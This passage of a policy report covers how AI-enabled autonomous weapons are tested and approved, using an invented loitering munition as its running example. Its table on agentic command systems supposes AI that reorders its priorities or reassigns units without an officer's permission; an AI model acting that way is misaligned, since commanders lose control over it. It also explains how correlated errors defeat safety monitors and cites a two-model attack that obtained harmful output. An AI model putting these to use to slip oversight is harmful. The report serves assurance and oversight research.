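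The weak point is the assumption that wrongful attacks increase in the same proportion as wrong labels. If a mislabelled object were also twice as likely to lead to an attack in reality as in simulation, the bound would be 1.9 per 1,000 and the munition would fail. Thirty live searches are too few to test the assumption. Critics can challenge it if it is stated in a written argument, but they could easily miss it in a list of test results.

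Doubts about individual rows also add up. If experts think each of the six rows is 95% likely to be true, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is only 74%. To raise that to 95%, each row would have to be more than 99% likely to be true. The probabilities for each row are expert judgements, and the guidebook acknowledges that the overall confidence in a case is difficult to calculate.

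Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, recommends planning tests backwards from the assurance case, working out first which arguments it needs, then what evidence would support them, and then which measurements and instruments would supply that evidence. For the example munition, testers would need to install a recorder before the live flights begin, because they could not count the 36 errors without a record of every image and label.

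### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets a precise specification. In model checking, a program examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, engineers use software to build a proof step by step. Either way, the result covers every case the specification defines, which no number of test runs can do.

The code that keeps the munition inside its search area is a good candidate for proof. At 30 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the munition turns in a circle with a radius of about 92 metres. If a wind of 15 metres a second blows it outwards, it travels about 176 metres further out before it starts to come back. A rule that starts the turn 250 metres from the boundary therefore leaves 74 metres to allow for the distance it flies while banking and for errors in its position. Engineers can prove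 that a munition following this rule never crosses the boundary, for every angle of approach and every wind up to 15 metres a second.

The proof applies to the model, which assumes a limit on the error in the munition's estimate of its position. If jamming shifts that estimate by 500 metres and the assumed limit is smaller, the munition can leave the area even though the proof is valid. Similarly, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) notes that a proof that software meets its requirements is only as good as the requirements. Simulation and flight tests remain useful because they can show that an assumption is false.

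Target recognition is much harder to verify because nobody can write a precise specification of what a bus looks like. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no small change in brightness will alter a network's label for one image, but the proof does not cover a different bus, or the same bus in snow. The guidebook also warns that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

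### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler, checkable component that watches the running system and blocks or overrides unsafe actions. Engineers don't have to understand everything the learned software might do, as long as the monitor can always stop the dangerous actions. The guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can steer the system into a safe state. The monitor works with any software that has a compatible interface, so engineers can retrain the recognition network without proving the monitor correct again.

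For the munition, a monitor could block any dive outside the search area, after 20 minutes of flight, or within 300 metres of a hospital marked on its map. These checks need only a clock, a map and a position. The hospital check is especially useful because it protects a building that the network might fail to recognise. But it doesn't protect a field hospital set up too recently to be on the map, and jamming can cause errors in the monitor's position.

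A monitor that blocks attacks on buses has to recognise buses. If it uses the label from the same network that chose the target, it adds no protection, because whenever that network labels a bus as a tank, the monitor receives the same wrong label. A second network helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

Suppose the munition begins ten wrongful attacks in 1,000 searches, and the monitor's own network misses one civilian vehicle in ten. If the two networks' errors were independent, the monitor would fail to stop one of the ten attacks. But these attacks all come from scenes the first network misclassified, and many of those are hard for any network. If the monitor misses six in ten of them, it fails to stop six attacks. Giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as a heat camera, should make the errors less alike, though it could still mistake a tractor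 for a military vehicle because both have hot engines.

Testing the two networks separately would give the one-in-ten figure and miss this problem. Testers have to run the monitor on scenes in which the munition fails, and simulation is valuable for finding enough of them. Testers should also count the correct attacks that the monitor blocks, as they should when testing operators.

Monitors also need their own tests because developers may not otherwise know how often they intervene or how well they work. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's equipment for broadcasting its position. A check for misaligned data, originally used to score tests, became part of the system that corrected the errors. Nobody set a standard for how well the correction should work or monitored it during tests, so the developers didn't know how often data was misaligned or how long the system took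 to recover. The munition's testers should therefore record every time the monitor intervenes. They also need to check that it intervenes early enough, because the munition can abandon a dive at the start but not in the last second.

### Limits on area, time and targets

Narrowing a weapon's mission reduces what testers have to prove. Restricting the example munition to daylight, dry weather, good visibility, low vegetation and land without buildings fixes five of its 15 factors and cuts the number of combinations from 30.5 billion to 9.8 million. That is still too many to test one by one, but testers can sample the remaining conditions far more densely, and they no longer need to simulate snow realistically.

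Limits on area and time also reduce the number of objects the munition can mistake for a target. If it passes 40 objects in a full search, it can wrongly attack at most one object in 40,000 and still meet its limit on wrongful attacks. In a two-minute search of one square kilometre, it might pass only four objects, so a rate of one in 4,000 would meet the same limit. Testers would then need to show it about 12,000 objects without a wrongful attack, instead of about 120,000.

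However, part of this gain comes from making a weaker claim. Covering the original ten square kilometres now takes ten searches, and a munition that only just met the limit could make ten wrongful attacks while searching 1,000 areas of that original size. The army should therefore also limit the total number of wrongful attacks expected in a campaign.

Keeping civilians out of the area reduces the danger itself. Suppose the munition attacks one in 500 of the civilian vehicles it meets. If it meets one civilian vehicle in every search, the rate is two wrongful attacks per 1,000 searches. If it meets one in only one search in 50, the rate falls to 0.04 per 1,000, even though the software is no better. The army would then need strong evidence from reconnaissance that civilians really do stay out, because tests of the munition can't show this.

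Armed forces already use limits like these. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time.

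Limits on area and time are easier to enforce than limits on target type. A monitor can check where and when the weapon operates, but a rule to attack only tanks depends on the same recognition software whose errors the rule is meant to limit. Restricting the target type helps most when the target is easy to recognize, such as a radar that transmits a distinctive signal.

### Staged fielding and monitoring in service

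An army can approve a weapon for some uses before others. Tate and colleagues propose licences for particular missions and conditions, which expand as evidence accumulates. In their example, a reconnaissance drone has trouble avoiding obstacles in high wind. It first gets a licence for light winds over flat ground, then separate ones for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles, and only later one for both together. With this order, testers don't have to assume that two conditions that are safe separately are also safe together.

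Porter and colleagues recommend a similar approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They model it on the training of hospital doctors, who begin with less risky tasks under supervision. The system would begin the same way and record what it would have done if it had been allowed to do more.

For the example munition, this could mean a first stage in which a person approves every attack. The software would record each target it selected, and reviewers would later compare these with other evidence of what was there. At 200 searches a day, the army would have 3,000 real searches in 15 days. If none of the selected targets would have led to a wrongful attack, that would support the limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches, this time with real scenes, dust and enemy forces. This is probably the best available way to get large numbers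 of realistic tests without waiting for the munition to kill the wrong people.

The sample would still leave out searches in which the radio link fails, because a person can approve attacks only while the link works. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 20% of searches, and the munition would make six wrongful attacks per 1,000 of those searches, perhaps because the enemy jams the places where it sets out decoys. The recorded searches could show no wrongful attacks even if the overall rate was 1.2 per 1,000. Reviewers may also miss errors if they have only the munition's own pictures, and the enemy may change tactics once people stop approving each attack.

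Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. The guidebook recommends collecting data continuously and having dedicated teams try to make the fielded system fail. An army can also decide in advance what results would lead it to suspend use of the munition. If the munition was approved on the assumption of no more than one false lock per 50 searches, 200 searches should produce about four at most. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which would be a good reason to suspend use.

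Monitoring in service works better for vehicles that return than for munitions, which usually destroy their own cameras and recorders. Another drone can film the result, but not in every search. Monitoring can therefore limit how long a fault goes unnoticed, but it can't replace evidence gathered before the weapon is used.

### What a review of testing for AI agents found

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined how well existing tests suit agentic AI in military command and control. Agentic systems pursue a goal through many steps, choosing sources and tools as they go. A planning system, for example, might develop options for a campaign and pass parts of the work to other AI agents. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They concluded that all eight assumptions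 are less reliable for agentic systems.

The review does not cover weapons as such, or classical machine learning, which includes networks that only label images. The last column below therefore applies the review's assumptions to the example munition and is not a finding of the review.

| Assumption behind the tests | How an agentic system can weaken it | The example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Reassigning a repair unit and the unit guarding an attack look like the same kind of action | Holds for manoeuvres, not for images |
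| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses its own sources | The sensors are fixed, but the scenes aren't |
| Connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain new tools after approval | Holds |
| Repeated runs sample one stable process | Small differences build up over many steps | Mostly holds for one software version |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Accumulated memory changes its behaviour | Fails if the enemy or terrain changes |
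| The objective stays fixed | It can reorder its priorities | Holds |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents act on each other's free-form messages | Partly holds |
| A person can supervise effectively | Recommendations arrive faster than staff can check them | Doubtful in a 15-second dive |

The munition is in some ways an easier case than a planning system, because its task, connections and possible actions are fixed. But a person has less time to intervene, and the munition's mistakes can kill someone directly.

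Richard and colleagues set out ten claims that an assurance case might include: three about specifying a system's behaviour, three about its stability and four about groups of agents. They found that the documented methods don't support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature. For example, nobody can currently show that a planning system always gives sound advice, but it may be possible to show that it can't reassign a unit guarding an attack without an officer's permission, because a program can check that rule before each action.

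One experiment the review cites shows why a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe. An attacker who combined two AI models obtained harmful output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve a military system, and the review inferred the weaknesses from documents instead of testing systems. Classified programmes may also have better methods. The review's conclusion about narrow claims is therefore well argued but tentative. It also leaves the question of whether people can supervise such systems to later research.

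### Whether reliable assurance is possible

The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the most optimistic view of combining evidence. It recommends building an assurance case from simulation, live tests, formal verification, monitors and testing after delivery, which should give officials "justified confidence" that the system will work as intended. This confidence falls short of certainty, since the guidebook also says that software whose workings testers can't inspect may perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It recommends certifying systems for specific tasks.

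Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A boundary monitor and a recognition test do this because the monitor depends on position and the test depends on images. But adding more layers might help little if they all rely on the same unrealistic images. Simulated tests, a second recognition network and an expert review could then all miss the same snow-covered bus.

Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses think that assurance is possible for bounded uses, though they expect compelling evidence to be hard to produce. Their approach relies partly on carefully specifying the missions and conditions in which a system is dependable. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) adds that testers should examine a system's reasons as well as its results. A vehicle that hits a tree might have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, not understood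 that trees are solid, planned badly, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. Tate argues that a system that consistently acts for the right reasons should also behave well in untested situations.

This is a sensible aim, but testers often can't read the reasons behind a learned component's output. A crude test, such as Shaya's blacked-out radar images, can expose a bad reason. Showing that no bad reasons remain is much harder, so the limits on use still matter. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for command systems.

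The Red Cross's 2026 paper *Autonomous weapons* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people directly. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons, including by limiting their use to situations without civilians. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover how a weapon is "designed or used", so the same munition might be acceptable against ships at sea but prohibited in a town.

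Others count more systems as unpredictable. According to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the UN Secretary-General, in a 2023 joint appeal with the Red Cross president, gave control by machine-learning algorithms as an example of what states should prohibit. Read literally, this would cover the example munition wherever the army used it. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also supports a ban on unpredictable systems.

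The disagreement is partly about what counts as prediction. With a well-supported failure rate, commanders can predict roughly how many wrongful attacks to expect in 100,000 searches, but not which bus the munition will hit. The Red Cross argues that commanders must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, and an average isn't enough for that. Artillery shells go astray too, but they usually land around a point that somebody chose, so a commander can judge who is at risk. The munition could mistakenly strike anywhere in its search area, hitting whatever happens to look like a tank.

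The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Red Cross would both, in practice, confine such weapons to limited areas and tasks. The two organizations differ over what happens when the evidence is missing. Under a licensing system, officials withhold approval until someone produces the evidence, but they can change their minds in wartime. A ban would take that decision away from them. Bounded assurance has the strongest technical case because the available methods work much better for narrow claims, but it depends on officials refusing the broad ones.

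### The comparison with soldiers

A common objection is that it seems unfair to demand proof from a machine when nobody tests soldiers exhaustively either. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) points out that armies don't try to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. They screen and train soldiers and accept reasonable confidence. Similarly, a driving examiner sees a learner on a few roads and issues a licence for thousands of others.

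The objection is right that no weapon could meet a standard of certainty, and a munition that made fewer mistakes than soldiers might save lives. But a short test works for people because examiners already know a great deal about them. Someone who can recognise a bus in sunshine will almost certainly recognise one with snow on its roof, and will know that there may be children inside. Examiners rely on this shared experience without testing it. They can't assume that a network with the same score in sunshine will also recognise a bus covered in snow.

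*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* draws on work by Roff and Danks, who argue that we trust people in unpredictable situations partly because we know what they believe and care about. It is much harder to develop that kind of trust in a machine. Soldiers don't always act on good values, but they can notice that an order makes no sense and ask about it or refuse.

Soldiers are also accountable, and the prospect of punishment gives them a reason to be careful. A munition can't be deterred by punishment, so responsibility stays with the people who built, approved and launched it. But punishment doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so accountability gives only limited reason to expect soldiers to be more reliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. Accountability matters more for making someone investigate and change those rules afterwards.

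A test of one munition applies to every identical copy, but an army learns little about other soldiers by testing one. This makes it practical to test a munition far more thoroughly than any soldier. The army also has more reason to do so, because identical copies share the same faults.

Armies could compare people and machines directly, and the guidebook recommends using human performance standards where suitable ones exist. Suppose crews make two wrongful attacks in 1,000 simulated searches and the munition makes one. The munition did better in simulation, but unrealistic images may affect people and networks differently, so the crews might do better in real scenes. The kind of error also matters, because commanders expect people to make mistakes in thick fog and can plan for that, but they may not expect a munition to attack a bus on a clear day.

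Human licensing also involves much more than a test. A young doctor may be supervised for years, and a driver who passes in a car can't legally drive a heavy lorry. The comparison with human licensing therefore supports restricted licences for weapons, long supervised use and a new examination when the job changes. It gives little support to approving a munition for general use just because it passed a short test that would be enough for a person.

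## Who demands the evidence and who checks it

Restricted licences only work if somebody outside the weapon's programme can demand the evidence and refuse approval without it. In the United States, that authority comes mainly from Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's testing manuals. Most of the people who exercise it work for the department that wants the weapon, and there have been fewer of them since 2025.

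### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires rigorous verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests. Together with training and tactics, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and seldom fail. The 2012 version said the same measures "will ensure" this. The newer wording is more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The department may not have meant to lower the standard, because the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure".

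Neither version sets a numerical standard. The 2023 directive refers to reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also requires an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so numbers may exist elsewhere. For the example munition, one official might accept 300 clean searches, which rule out failure rates above about 1%, while another might require 2,995. Both could say their results gave sufficient confidence. Different weapons warrant different numbers, because a gun that defends a ship at sea and a munition that searches farmland endanger different people. Officials could still be required to write down a number for each weapon before its tests begin.

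Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the tests were realistic, that someone will monitor the weapon in service, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, mission, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but a legal review is still required. The 2012 waiver said so expressly. The 2023 waiver doesn't mention the legal review, which is required by a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover.

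Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. If the military no longer required that, testers would have to find out which targets the same software selects on its own. The directive forbids commanders from making that change without specific approval.

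Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited new capabilities, new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. The presidential memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days is dated June 5, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by September 3. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

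The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Test data that developers don't see

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually called Manual 5000.101, gives more detailed rules. It divides the data for a learned component into four sets. Developers teach the software with training data and adjust it with validation data. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It can't contain examples from the other three, and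 it has to include both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

If developers had the independent set, they could tune the software to those particular scenes, perhaps without meaning to. Even a secret set gradually loses its value. Suppose the testers hold 500 scenes, the munition fails 20, and the engineers need those 20 to fix the fault. The next version may pass all 500, but 20 are no longer independent and the old version already passed the other 480. The testers therefore need new scenes, and the manual provides for the set to grow over time.

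The manual also allows simulated images in the independent set. If the testers produce them with the developer's simulator, the developer will not have seen the scenes, but the images will have the same simulator errors as the developer's own. Only real images, or images from a simulator validated under the companion manual, 5000.102, can protect against these shared errors.

Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, with coverage planned once test procedures mature. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of weapons that use either, but testers have no detailed rules to follow.

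The manual seems to have no later public version. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its general policies on weapons testing by the end of the year, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The White House memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. The methods go to White House officials for review first, and parts of them may stay classified.

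### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is the main check on a programme's own testers. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists its authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
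| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 20 of them vacant. By either count, most of the posts were gone within weeks, and only some have come back. Land warfare, which would likely cover a munition launched by ground troops, has regained one of the 15 posts it lost.

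The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight. Under Directive 3000.09, a programme that leaves the list must still hold realistic tests. But unless it is a major programme, the office no longer has to approve its test plan and no longer judges whether the results give sufficient confidence.

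Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The expected savings were $300 million a year. Slow testing is a problem, and GAO's 2025 audit found that the Pentagon's test policies lag behind the practice of leading companies, which test in repeated short cycles and get products to market faster. The audit made 13 recommendations, and one of its main remedies was to involve testers earlier, when programmes plan how to develop and buy a weapon. A smaller office has fewer testers available for that work.

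The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. One of the gaps is in electronic warfare, which matters for any drone that has to fly through jamming. These warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO hasn't identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Still, a cut this deep probably means that contractors' simulation results get less scrutiny.

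A second GAO audit, published on October 14, 2026, surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Some are weapons, and others process surveillance or support decisions. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives the main answers:

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
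- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are guidelines and not binding rules.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is arguably good news, because teams are supposed to look for risks. The last is more troubling, because later monitoring is often the reason given for accepting thin evidence beforehand. But ten projects are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. The division that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to the audit.

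### Reusing results and buying what works

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, many of which are not autonomous weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must use clearances and test results accepted by other services or agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues if testing indicates low or manageable risk.

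Reusing results makes sense when the conditions match. Repeating a test of a jammer's range at five bases wastes time, and drones can attack those bases while officials wait. But the same threat can appear in very different surroundings. Suppose an automatic gun mistakes one bird in 1,000 for a drone. At a desert base where five birds fly past each day, that means a false alarm about once in 200 days. At a coastal base with 500 birds a day, it means one about every two days. The desert result for hitting drones may carry over to the coast, but the daily false-alarm rate doesn't, so officials who reuse a file need to know which results apply to their base.

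The memo also changes officials' incentives. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, and that a corrected version of November 5 requires delays and denials to be recorded as a "risk of inaction". Defending the policy in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it wouldn't accept a slow bureaucracy when the threat moves fast. The Pentagon's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Making officials justify delay is reasonable, but an official with weak evidence and 30 days to answer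 may now find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on September 30 to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Its leaders wrote in a letter on October 19 that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. MeriTalk's description of the letter gives no start date for operational testing. The project is due to produce a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo schedules talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year and says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

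Exercises are good at exposing weapons that look impressive only on paper, but poor at comparing rare errors. Ordinary soldiers in heat and dust quickly find out whether a drone launches, flies and keeps its link. But suppose munition A hits its target in 80% of launches and makes a wrongful attack in one in 100, while munition B hits in 70% and makes a wrongful attack in one in 2,000. If each flies 50 times, A will score more hits about 85% of the time, and there is a 61% chance that it makes no wrongful attack. The competition would usually select A, even though it is 20 times more dangerous to bystanders. To avoid this, the organisers would need to set a separate limit on wrongful attacks and require evidence from simulation and staged trials that a munition meets it before it can compete.

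### What Congress may require

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on June 8, 2026 that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely adopts their bill's text, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the existing reviews into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and give operators a way to intervene. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

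It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for testers, because near misses happen often enough to compare with a simulator's predictions and programmes have little reason to share them voluntarily. The operational test office would be responsible for making sure that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

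None of these provisions was law in early December 2026, and they could still change or be dropped. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House and Senate had each produced a version of the defence bill and were negotiating a final one. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive by itself.

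### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers also have to approve a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a country studies or develops the weapon, and it also covers weapons bought from abroad. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development begins and a full one before the weapon is fielded.

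Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a shell, the third answer depends largely on how widely the shots scatter. For the example munition, it depends on what its recognition software leads it to attack, so the reviewers need the testers' results.

Simulated results can help lawyers approve a weapon for some uses and rule out others by showing that it fails in particular conditions. In the invented results for four settings, the munition made one wrongful attack per 10,000 searches over farmland and 90 per 10,000 over snowy villages. A reviewer could hardly ignore that difference, even if both figures were somewhat wrong. Simulated results can also support an estimate of the error rate in the permitted conditions, if live trials have validated the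 simulator for that purpose.

The law doesn't set a permitted error rate. Lawyers who know that the munition makes one wrongful attack in 2,000 searches can still disagree about whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough. Reviewers also can't determine in advance whether a later attack will be proportionate. A favourable review means that the weapon has some lawful uses, but a commander who launches it into a crowded town may still break the law.

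Article 36 lets each country decide how to conduct its reviews. It doesn't require governments to publish them or let outsiders examine the evidence, and few governments publish any. An outsider usually can't tell whether the lawyers saw thousands of validated runs or a contractor's summary. The September memo sets a ten-day target for counter-drone legal reviews, starting once the lawyers have the information they need. That may be plenty for a jammer, but it is enough for a learning system only if someone has already tested it and explained the limits of those tests in terms a lawyer can use.

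### Britain and China

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its Article 36 reviews. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI doesn't rule out autonomy in weapons but rejects systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 the ministry added a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers systems from design to disposal. British defence programmes also have to produce a safety case, a form of assurance case.

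British policy still leaves its central terms undefined. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined. The British phrase "context-appropriate" involvement is as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Testers in either country would need someone to turn the phrase into a specific requirement, such as how many seconds an operator must have to stop an attack.

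China has published much less about how it tests weapons, and there is no well-known public Chinese counterpart to Manual 5000.101. Its clearest statement is a 2022 paper for the UN talks that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself beyond what people expect. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, hardly any real weapon would count as unacceptable. The example munition wouldn't, however badly it performed in tests, as long as its operator could call off the mission. China is party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons, but outsiders know little about how it does so.

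### What the UN talks have agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. One restates the duty to review new weapons, and another calls for assessing and reducing risk throughout design, development, testing and deployment. The principles don't specify how much testing is enough, who should do it, or whether anyone else may see the results.

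Negotiators in Geneva came close to agreeing on stronger language in September 2026. A draft required AI-based weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", and a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. On the last day of talks, the American and Russian delegations got these provisions removed over about 15 hours. This account comes from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, which cites a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the closed meetings.

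The two deleted words would not have set a failure rate either, but a government that had promised reliability would have found it harder to refuse requests for its test results. Human Rights Watch warned that weaker rules could mean more civilian casualties and less accountability. Delegations were due to meet again in November to decide whether the talks should lead to a formal mandate or a treaty. Any binding duty to test would still depend on the treaty's text and on which countries joined it.
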